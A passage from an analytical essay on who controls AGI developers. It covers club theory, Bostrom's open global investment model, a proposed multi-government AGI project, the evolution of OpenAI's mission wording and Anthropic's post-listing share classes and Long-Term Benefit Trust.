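In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), the economist James Buchanan asked how many people should share a good. For a purely private good, such as a sandwich, the answer is one person or one family. Any number of people can share a purely public good without getting in each other's way. Many goods fall between the two. Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) describes how roads, parks and libraries become congested, and gives congestion as one reason most clubs limit their membership.

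A swimming pool shows how the limit works. Suppose a pool costs $9,000 a year, which the members split equally. Each member would pay $1,000 to have it alone, and every additional swimmer makes it worth $10 less to each of them. With 30 members, each pays $300 and loses $290 to crowding, for a net benefit of $410. A 31st member would save each of the others $9.68 in fees but cost them $10 in crowding, so the members stop admitting people at 30.

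The person the club turns away would have gained about $410, while its 30 members would have lost less than $10 in total. If the club counted everyone's benefit equally, it would keep admitting people until it had about 50 members. It stops at 30 because it maximises the benefit per member, which doesn't include the benefit to people outside the club.

This does little harm in the case of swimming pools, because the newcomer could offer the members $10 to make up for the crowding or join other rejected swimmers to build another pool. But most people could not buy their way into the group that controls an AGI developer, and few could afford to start a competitor.

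AI models are less prone to crowding than pools, since a developer with enough computing power can serve millions of users at once. Control and profit do get crowded, because each new voting member dilutes the others' votes and each new owner dilutes the others' share of the profits. A club of founders would therefore probably keep control within a very small group, even while selling its product to nearly everyone.

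Its members might still care about outsiders. In the earlier example, a six-month delay cost the owners $10 billion and spared outsiders $30 billion of harm. Members who owned the whole company would choose the delay if they were willing to give up more than about 33 cents of their own money to spare a stranger a dollar of harm. Outsiders' safety would then depend on the members' generosity and on whom they later admitted as members.

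Buchanan might have objected to founders deciding what is good for humanity. According to *Retrospectives*, an article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, he devised his theory of clubs for a kind of economics that assumes outside observers cannot know people's preferences. His clubs were meant to let each person pay exactly what they wanted for a shared good. A developer that promises to benefit humanity has to judge the wishes of billions of people who have never joined it, paid it or voted for its board.

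### A company open to the whole world

If the problem with clubs is that they ignore outsiders' interests, one solution is to admit far more people. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes this and makes the strongest case for leaving AGI to companies with ordinary stockholders. The companies could be standard corporations or PBCs, and individuals, pension funds and governments could all buy shares.

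Bostrom prefers companies partly because corporate law is old and familiar. Courts have long enforced property rights and stockholders' votes, while nobody knows how well a new institution designed for AGI would work under pressure.

The other main argument concerns expropriation, in which a government seizes a company or taxes away its profits. An AGI company would be an obvious target, especially if it became vital to national security or people blamed it for mass unemployment. Rival countries that expected to be shut out might race to build their own AGI or sabotage the leader. If influential people at home and abroad owned shares, they would have a reason to oppose a seizure, and rivals would have a share in the leader's success. Multinational companies do the same when they bring in prominent local families as co-investors in countries with unreliable courts. *Open Global Investment*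 adds safeguards such as public pledges against nationalisation, data centres in several countries, and remote switches that a group of foreign governments could jointly use to shut the data centres down.

Most people in the world own little or no stock, so they would get few votes and little profit. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse. The US has 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that belonged to the US government would exclude the other 95.8%. He compares stock ownership with a US project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. World stock ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a US project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. Charities, religious organisations and governments could also buy shares for people too poor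 to invest, and taxes on the profits would pay for public services.

The comparison probably makes companies look better than they should. It assumes that ownership of an AGI company would be as widespread as ownership of stocks in general, but founders and early investors usually hold large blocks. Votes can be even more concentrated, since one version of the proposal gives some shares one vote and others 1,000. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widespread too. But founders have little reason to agree, and Anthropic's founders kept their voting majority when the company listed.

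Critics object that the plan would enrich founders and early investors, whose work may have made a catastrophe more likely. Defenders reply that these people invested under the existing rules, and that governments should be slow to confiscate the proceeds afterwards. A government could still tax gains above, say, $1 trillion at a higher rate. But the model depends on assuring investors that they will keep most of their money, and higher taxes on the winners weaken that assurance.

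In the cheating model, protecting owners from expropriation also increases the temptation to cheat. If an owner expects a 50% chance of losing a gain of 10,000 to the government, the expected gain is only 5,000, so removing that risk doubles the expected gain from cheating. Bostrom could fairly answer that fear of seizure might also make companies and countries more reckless, and that regulation is supposed to prevent cheating. But he accepts that regulators could not keep up if AI advanced very fast, and that the outcome would then depend heavily on the values and competence of a few people in key positions. He suggests close contact between the company and the government, perhaps with officials working inside the company.

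Wide ownership could make a company more careful, because more of the people it might harm would be stockholders. A stockholder who might lose a job, or their life, to unsafe AGI has reasons to vote for caution apart from the share price. Delaware law does not require directors to serve these wider interests, as the Meta case showed, so stockholders would have to press for them through their votes. Bostrom also expects that foreign governments could sue a PBC that neglected its public benefit. They could do so only as stockholders with a large enough stake, and *Drakes Landing* suggests that they would usually lose.

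### A project run by several governments

Governments could instead build AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its proposal on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment. The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project.

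The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15%. A further 23% would be for sale, and 10% would go to all countries that agreed not to train such models themselves. Half of that 10% would be split equally between countries and half by population, so people with no capital would get something through their governments. If the project were worth $1 trillion and every country took part, the 10% would be worth about $12 per person worldwide. The share would be worth much more if AGI proved as valuable as its developers hope.

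Forethought tentatively prefers this plan to regulated private companies, mainly because a project without competitors could pause when a system looked dangerous, while a company in a competitive market might lose its lead by pausing. The drawbacks include bureaucracy, less innovation and the danger of putting so much power in one place. Bostrom adds that treaties take a long time to negotiate, that governments would have to find the money, and that secrets would be hard to keep in a project with staff from many countries. He grants that some countries might see an official collaboration as more legitimate than a foreign company.

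The project would also resemble a club. Forethought chose the founders for their existing intelligence-sharing arrangements and their role in supplying advanced chips, and concedes that the list is "unjust to most of the world's population". Officials could not keep the profits for themselves, but like nonprofit managers they could enjoy the power.

The plan therefore relies on physical controls as well as good intentions. The developers would encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. Each founder's leadership would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The US could settle most questions with its own votes, but major ones, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of all votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If the US broke the agreement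 and tried to take over the data centres, half of which would be in the US, the plan would depend on its allies being willing to switch them off.

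## What developers' own documents say they are for

In the model of cheating, reputation restrains managers only if outsiders know what the managers have promised. Several AGI developers have promised to benefit humanity, but it is unclear which people would have to benefit, and by how much.

### What "the greatest good of the greatest number" could mean

People often sum up the idea of serving everyone as "the greatest good of the greatest number". The phrase goes back to the philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who wrote in 1725 that the best action produces the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers. Jeremy Bentham, an English philosopher and legal reformer, made it famous in 1776 by calling the greatest happiness of the greatest number the measure of right and wrong. The phrase became the motto of utilitarianism, the theory that people should act to produce the most well-being overall.

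The motto combines a large amount of good with a large number of people who enjoy it, but sometimes it is impossible to achieve both. Suppose a developer in a world of ten people can release AGI in one of three ways. The figures are gains and losses in well-being.

| Option | Who gets what | Total | People who gain | Worst result for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One person gets 100, nine get nothing | 100 | 1 | 0 |
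| B | Nine people get 6 each, one loses 5 | 49 | 9 | −5 |
| C | Everyone gets 4 | 40 | 10 | 4 |

If the greatest good means the largest total, A is best, even though nine people get nothing. If it means what the majority would choose, B is best, because nine of the ten prefer it to C and at least eight prefer it to A. If it means that everyone gains, only C qualifies, although it has the smallest total.

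Late in life, Bentham preferred to shorten the motto to "the greatest happiness", because "the greatest number" seemed to allow a majority of 2,001 people to take everything from a minority of 2,000.

A would look worse if the figures were money, because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Suppose everyone starts with 10, and each doubling of a person's money adds one unit of well-being. The winner in A goes from 10 to 110, a gain of about 3.5 units. In C, ten people go from 10 to 14, a total gain of about 4.9 units. In B, the nine winners gain about 6.1 units and the loser, whose money halves, loses one, so the net gain is about 5.1 units, slightly more than in C. A developer that made its owners enormously rich could therefore create the most money without creating the most well-being.

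But A leaves more to share. If the winner split 100 in cash equally, everyone would get 10, more than anybody gets under B or C. Much of the optimism about AGI rests on the same hope, that it will create enough wealth for everyone to have plenty. The nine people who get nothing under A would reasonably ask who could make the winner share.

The choice can change again if future people count. Suppose A carries a 1% risk of a disaster that would prevent 1,000 people from ever being born, and each of their lives would have been worth 20. The expected loss is 200, twice what A gains, so A becomes the worst of the three. Philosophers disagree about whether to count these people, since it is unclear whether someone who never exists has lost anything. But anyone who does count them has a strong reason to accept a long delay to reduce even a small risk of human extinction.

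Bentham counted the suffering of animals too. A strict promise of the greatest good would therefore cover more than humanity.

### What AGI projects said they wanted in 2017 and 2020

Companies were promising to use AGI for humanity's benefit years before ChatGPT. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to find every active project to build AGI and record what each was building it for. Baum, who directs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, searched 11 technical surveys, two online lists, several years of the field's journal and conference papers, and the web, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, also searched the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub,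 followed up readers' suggestions, and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

The researchers then sorted the projects by their stated goals, and a project could have more than one goal. They counted only explicit statements by the project or its team, and ignored those of a parent company. A company that sold AI software therefore counted as seeking profit only if it said so. Plans to cure disease or end poverty counted as humanitarian.

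The counts below apply the 2020 rules to both surveys.

| Stated goal | 2017 survey (45 projects) | 2020 survey (72 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit humanity | 19 | 38 |
| Advance knowledge | 23 | 26 |
| Benefit advanced beings, perhaps including the AGI | 2 | 5 |
| Make a profit | 1 | 3 |
| Benefit ecosystems | 3 | 3 |
| Benefit animals | 2 | 3 |
| No goal found | 10 | 18 |

Most of the apparent rise in humanitarian goals comes from the wider search, which found many small companies that Baum had missed. When Fitzgerald and colleagues used the wider search to reconstruct the field as it stood in 2017, they found 70 projects, of which 33 (47%) had humanitarian goals. Three years later, the share had risen only to 53%.

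By 2020, private companies ran 39 of the projects, universities 15, listed companies six, nonprofits six and governments three. Seven belonged to no institution. Four projects are counted twice because they had two kinds of host. OpenAI, for example, was both a nonprofit and a private company.

Projects at companies were more likely than other projects to say they were working for humanity. Fitzgerald and colleagues found this goal at 26 of the 45 projects at for-profit companies (58%), which leaves 12 of the other 27 (44%). Academics mostly said they wanted to advance knowledge. Only three projects gave profit as a goal, and three of the corporate projects explicitly rejected it. No project said it was building AGI for military advantage or for the personal benefit of its builders.

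Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that their method probably understates the profit motive, and that sorting the goals took a lot of judgement. For example, DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, listed climate change among the problems it wanted to solve. The researchers classed this goal as humanitarian because DeepMind spoke of helping humanity, but the aim could also have been to protect nature.

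Projects that stated humanitarian goals were more likely to pay some attention to safety. Of the 20 projects whose only stated goal was to benefit humanity, 11 at least acknowledged the safety problems of AGI, compared with four of the 11 whose only stated goal was to advance knowledge. The sample is small, and the researchers had to rely on public statements for both the goals and the safety work, so the difference might only mean that some teams published more about their projects.

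The surveys covered OpenAI, DeepMind and research groups at Facebook and Microsoft, but they predate Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Safe Superintelligence. They still show that by 2020 AGI companies usually promised to benefit humanity.

### OpenAI's announcement and Charter

OpenAI has published more about its purpose than most developers, and has revised it more often. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money for investors. It also said it would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders", encourage its researchers to publish their work, and share any patents with the world.

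Taken literally, choosing what is most likely to benefit humanity differs from seeking the greatest good. Suppose one plan has a 95% chance of a gain of 10, another has an 80% chance of a gain of 100, and either gains nothing if it fails. The first is more likely to benefit humanity, but its expected gain is 9.5, against 80 for the second. The founders probably did not intend this distinction, but both a cautious developer and a bold one could find support in their sentence.

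The wording of OpenAI's 2015 announcement has since changed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), a copy that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, put online the same day, includes the founders' belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words from OpenAI's website. In the copy now on OpenAI's site, the sentence ends at "as possible", so it no longer makes safety a limit on how widely OpenAI would spread the technology.

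Within days of OpenAI's launch, the philosopher Patrick Lin asked in an interview who would get to define a good outcome for humanity (excerpted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015). Lin noted that some of OpenAI's backers were known for libertarian views that the wider public might not share, and added that removing the profit motive would not stop things from going wrong.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and gave the organization's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power".

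The Charter also contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Publishing it gave no member of the public a right to sue, but the sentence had some legal support elsewhere. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, the operating agreement of OpenAI's earlier commercial subsidiary said that the primary duty of those running the subsidiary was to advance the charitable mission.

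The Charter's most unusual promise is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI feared that developers nearing AGI would race each other and skimp on safety. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be that project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

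OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others ensure that AGI goes well. Developers tend to treat this aim and being the one to build AGI as the same, but the promise separates them. A company that took it seriously might one day have to give up most of its expected profits to help a rival.

The conditions on OpenAI's promise to help a rival leave it plenty of room to avoid doing so. OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values and cared enough about safety, and it could conclude that none did. The promise applies only to a project that is ahead, so OpenAI does not have to act on it while it believes it is in the lead. The promise also seems to assume that only one project will be ahead. If two careful rivals were equally close to AGI, the Charter does not explain which one OpenAI should help, or how helping one would slow the other.

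### The removal of "safely"

US charities also describe their mission every year on Form 990, a tax return that anyone can read. The IRS can use the description to judge whether a charity still qualifies for its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's wording for 2016 to 2024.

The first version of OpenAI's mission statement closely followed the founding announcement, adding that OpenAI wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology" and spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. In 2018 OpenAI dropped a promise to share its plans openly. In 2021 it stopped saying it would help the world build safe AI and said it would develop and deploy the technology itself. It added the word "safely" only in 2022, when the mission became to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The form for 2024 replaced the whole statement with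 one sentence: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

Ebrahim, who first noticed the cut, saw it as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) wrote that every earlier filing had included the word "safely", but the article's own list shows it only for 2022 and 2023. The list also has six versions of the mission, which makes five changes rather than the six in the title. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

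There is a fair case that OpenAI was not trying to disown safety. The short version of its mission closely matches the wording of the 2018 Charter, so it was not new in 2024. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written before the restructuring, quotes nearly the same phrase from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed three weeks after the restructuring, still refers in a later passage to AI that "safely benefits humanity". OpenAI would probably have removed that phrase as well if it wanted to disown safety.

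But the restructuring made the exact wording of the mission more important. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the directors of OpenAI Group PBC to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. Suppose a new model could speed up the search for a cancer drug but might also help someone make a biological weapon. A director who wanted to release it could argue that the drug would benefit humanity and that the mission includes nothing about caution. Ebrahim fears that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission does not explicitly refer to it.

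Other texts weaken that director's argument. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. Delaware also required OpenAI to use the Charter's principles, which include long-term safety. In California, OpenAI agreed to publish the Charter as the principles it would use. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomes this as a renewal of the promise to stop competing, but points out that the promise does not legally bind the company because it is missing from the certificate of incorporation.

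OpenAI's deletion of "safely" from a tax form probably took little legal protection away from the public. The same edit also removed the words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which seems more informative. OpenAI now has stockholders who can receive unlimited profits, so it could hardly have kept that phrase.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published in April 2026, lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) contrasted the Charter's duty to humanity with a passage in which Altman says that society must contend with each new level of AI capability. The new text mentions neither a fiduciary duty nor the promise to stop competing. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

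The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so OpenAI now has both documents. Altman promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but the post does not say which document takes precedence if they conflict. The Charter has the stronger claim to take precedence, because the agreements with the two states mention only it.

### Charters and slogans compared

A company can state its purpose in its charter, which is the founding document it files with a state, or only on its website. A purpose in the charter can shape the directors' duties. A slogan on a website does not change whom the directors must serve, though it can get the company into trouble if it misleads customers or investors. Most large stock companies, including Alphabet and Meta, have charters that permit any lawful business.

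Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing its shares, sets out the purpose stated in the company's charter. For companies whose charters have no public purpose, the table uses their own announcements and mission statements. Meta's statement comes from a 2025 letter by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's from its 2023 launch, Safe Superintelligence's from its 2024 founding statement, and Mistral's from a 2024 announcement.

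| Organisation | Legal form | Stated purpose | Named beneficiary | Is the purpose binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit that controls a Delaware PBC | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | All of humanity | Yes, in the charters of both the nonprofit and the company |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Humanity, over the long term | Yes, in its charter |
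| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a Delaware stock company | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Humanity | No |
| Meta | Delaware stock company | Bring personal superintelligence to everyone | Everyone, as users | No |
| Microsoft | Washington State stock company | Empower every person and organisation on the planet to achieve more | Every person and organisation | No |
| SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI | Part of a stock company | Understand the true nature of the universe | None | No |
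| Safe Superintelligence | Private for-profit company | Build a single product, a safe superintelligence | None | No public commitment in a charter |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Unravel the mystery of AGI | None | No |
| Mistral | Private French company | Make the most advanced AI ubiquitous | None, beyond its users | No |
| Ai2 | US nonprofit | Develop AI for the common good | The public | Its charitable purpose is, but the slogan is not |
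| LawZero | Canadian nonprofit | Develop AI that is safe by design, as a global public good | The public worldwide | Its nonprofit purpose is, but the slogan is not |

A company can give up a binding purpose. Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation, which is much like a PBC, but dropped that status in 2024. OpenAI cannot do this so easily, because the Foundation must approve any change to the company's stated benefit and must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting.

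A purpose can also be less binding than a company's description of it suggests. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that a PBC, unlike a conventional company, "is required to advance its stated mission", but the statute only requires it to balance that mission with other interests. OpenAI's sentence is more accurate for safety and security decisions, where its agreements with the two states set a stricter rule. Anthropic describes the three-way balance accurately on the first pages of its filing.

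The two nonprofits at the end of the table differ from the other developers because they are not trying to win a race to AGI, so they have not had to choose between their purpose and the rewards of winning one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in 2025 to work on AI that is safe by design, and named it after Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm humanity. Ai2, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, mostly publishes open models and research.

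### Who claims to serve humanity

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all claim to serve humanity as a whole, and Ai2 and LawZero make much the same claim. Microsoft and Meta also speak of everyone, but mainly as users of their products. That promise is narrower, because a translator who loses work to an AI system may gain very little from having access to it.

DeepSeek and xAI describe their work as a search for knowledge, as most academic projects did in 2020. Safe Superintelligence does not name a beneficiary, though its founders presumably think a safe superintelligence would be good for everyone.

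None of them promises the greatest good in a strict sense. OpenAI comes closest to promising that everyone will gain, and by that standard C is the best of the three options. But a promise to benefit all of humanity only sets a minimum. If OpenAI could give each of the ten people 4 but gave them 1, it would still have kept its promise, although a utilitarian would object to the waste.

Even the minimum can be read in two ways. If "all of humanity" means each person separately, the promise is extremely demanding, because one worker losing a job without compensation would break it. If it means humanity taken together, A would satisfy it, since the total rises by 100 and nobody loses anything. The Charter's promises about the benefit of all and the concentration of power suggest the more demanding reading. But no developer could realistically guarantee that such a disruptive technology will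 leave nobody worse off, so OpenAI probably means something in between, perhaps that nearly everyone should gain and that society should compensate those who lose.

Altman's language is closer to Bentham's. In the post, he writes of decisions that can help "maximize the good" and of putting AI in the hands of "as many people as possible". The first phrase describes what good decisions could achieve but does not commit OpenAI to making them, and the second is about access. Altman also writes that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share in the wealth, which leaves the hardest part of the promise to them. This is reasonable, since a company cannot run a tax system, but it means that OpenAI could fully succeed at its own part and still produce something like A.

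Anthropic's charter is the clearest of the group about time, because "long-term benefit" suggests that future generations count as well as people alive now. It doesn't specify how to divide that benefit. If a small group grew very rich while humanity prospered for centuries, Anthropic could claim to have achieved its purpose. The balancing duty also doesn't require its directors to seek the greatest good, even if they think they know what it is.

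The vagueness has some advantages. A charter that required the largest total gain would oblige directors to choose A, and they might use gains for billions to excuse serious harm to a few people. A charter that required everyone to gain could let one person who lost out block a cure for cancer. Founders writing in 2015 or 2021 also knew very little about what AGI would look like. But the vaguer the purpose, the more it depends on the judgement of whoever controls the organisation, which was Lin's worry.

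A claim to benefit humanity no longer sets a developer apart by itself. In 2020, more than half of the corporate AGI projects made this claim, including those of small, little-known companies. A careless company can put it on a website as easily as a careful one.

A stated aim of serving humanity means more when the developer writes it into its charter. Among the for-profit companies in the table, only OpenAI Group and Anthropic have a binding purpose that names humanity. Their directors may openly give up profit for the public's sake. Google DeepMind has a similar slogan, but Alphabet's directors still have their ordinary duty to stockholders.

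OpenAI's documents go further than Anthropic's in some respects. The Delaware Department of Justice treats all of humanity as the legal beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit. The company's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions, whereas Anthropic's directors must always balance its charter purpose with two other interests. How much these differences matter depends on who can enforce or override the documents.

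OpenAI has also started to describe its mission in ways that make the company sound more like others. Taylor writes that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more money the Foundation will have for charitable work. That is true of any company with a charitable stockholder. Not For Private Gain similarly objects to the idea that OpenAI fulfils its mission mainly by making useful AI tools, since every AI company does that. It argues that the promise to stop competing keeps OpenAI's mission distinct, because the promise could require OpenAI not to build AGI at all.

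## Who can enforce or override the mission: evidence from filed documents

OpenAI's promise to stop competing, like any purpose in a charter, protects the public only while someone can hold the directors to it and nobody can delete it. Charters, share terms and agreements with state officials show who appoints a developer's directors, who can dismiss them, and who must consent to changes in the rules.

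### Anthropic's five classes of stock

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, public investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). They got a claim on future profits but almost no influence, because Anthropic's five classes of stock separate economic rights from voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | Yes | One per share, but no more than 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists |
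| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote decides stockholder proposals and elects three of the seven directors, and the Trust elects the other four. Anthropic calls this structure "novel" in its registration statement. Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*) quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

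Older investors gave up influence too. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted on LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) shortly before the listing, says that holders of voting preferred stock then elected one director and common stockholders elected two. The founders' share now decides all three seats. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve the change, so they had a chance to object.

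### The founders' share

A limited liability company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders holds the Class F share. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists them as the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann is not in the group, although Anthropic told Dina it was still fair to call him a co-founder.

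The founders vote the share as a block, and a majority of them decides how. Four people can therefore outvote all other stockholders combined. If no majority agrees, the 50.1% is split in proportion to the Class A votes.

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic hire outside auditors to check its safety tests, and 70% of the Class A votes support it. If four of the seven founders oppose the proposal, it gets only 34.9% of the total vote (70% of 49.9%) and fails. If the founders deadlock, the Class F votes also split 70 to 30, and the proposal passes with 70%. The rule therefore gives public investors real power on the rare occasions when the founders deadlock. Seven founders cannot deadlock if they all vote yes or no, so a deadlock would normally require one to abstain or leave.

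The Class F share ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it. If only three remain, two of them could apparently still cast 50.1% of the votes. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic goes public* that the share could last five years or thirty.

The founders can keep this power while owning little of Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, about a tenth of which belong to the seven founders. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the votes. They may also keep control of the votes attached to some donated shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on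 Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

Once the Class F share is gone, ordinary stockholders will decide the general vote, but they won't be able to replace the board quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, explains that the directors will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Many large US companies have abandoned this arrangement because it makes directors less responsive to stockholders. It also makes hostile takeovers harder, and Anthropic has long worried about the wrong people gaining control of AI.

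### The Trust and its trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but Popular AI points out that, under the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against releasing it. They could also remove the four directors they had elected and appoint others who would stop the release. Stokel-Walker asked Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, who has the final say over such a release. Frazier said he had not seen an explicit answer in the prospectus.

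The Trust has five seats, four of which were filled when Anthropic listed. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair given the trustees' backgrounds, although they can take advice and could appoint directors who know more about AI.

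Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals, and must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before making an appointment. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder or group. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, so an executive helps oversee nominations even though the Trust is meant to keep the board independent of the executives.

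The Trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by the stockholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. For about five months, the Trust's directors could not outvote the others. The trustees could have ended this by appointing someone, and nothing suggests that the board split along these lines, but a body that exists to hold a majority should not go without one for so long. Zinner adds that one of the Trust's four seats now requires additional approval, which could make future vacancies slower to fill.

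### Overruling the Trust

Critics have long suspected that the Trust is weaker than it looks. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early post, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust.

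The charter in force before the listing did not contain that power. According to loops, it allowed the Trust's special stock to become ordinary stock only if the Trust itself agreed, along with supermajorities of several classes of stockholders. Any way around the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. A separate voting agreement was also unpublished. The Trust seemed to be a party to it, and it might have limited the Trust's choice of directors. loops thought the listing might make both documents public. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement, including its charter and its financing deals with suppliers.

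The new share classes changed who can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders can do so if the employees join them, which implies that the founders can't do it alone, even with 50.1% of the general vote. This would also explain why the Class E shares exist, since they have no claim on profits and carry votes only on what Popular AI describes as specified protections.

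The size of the required majority determines how much the employees' consent protects the Trust. If half of the employees' votes were enough, a popular chief executive could probably win them in a dispute with four little-known trustees. A requirement of 85% would give a fairly small group of worried researchers a veto. Accounts of the filing are vague about the figure. Vonk writes of "a few narrow matters", and Stokel-Walker describes substantial agreement among a variety of parties. Anyone relying on the Trust would need the exact figure from the governing documents.

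Employees are also an odd choice of guardian, because they work for the people whose power the Trust is meant to check, and most of them own stock that could lose value in a long delay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the staff revolted in his favour. But employees know far more about Anthropic's models than outside investors do, and many joined because of its mission.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T stock. According to KSL, if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions only require directors to balance public benefit against other interests, so the new holder could appoint directors who cared little about public benefit.

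Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. It would then still elect most of the board, and no other group would have a guaranteed majority of the general vote. If that is right, the current trustees' habits matter less than the character of the successors they eventually choose.

### Anthropic's partners and its charitable fund

According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4%. Neither has any general votes, nor do Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, which bought stock alongside Google in a $26 billion private sale.

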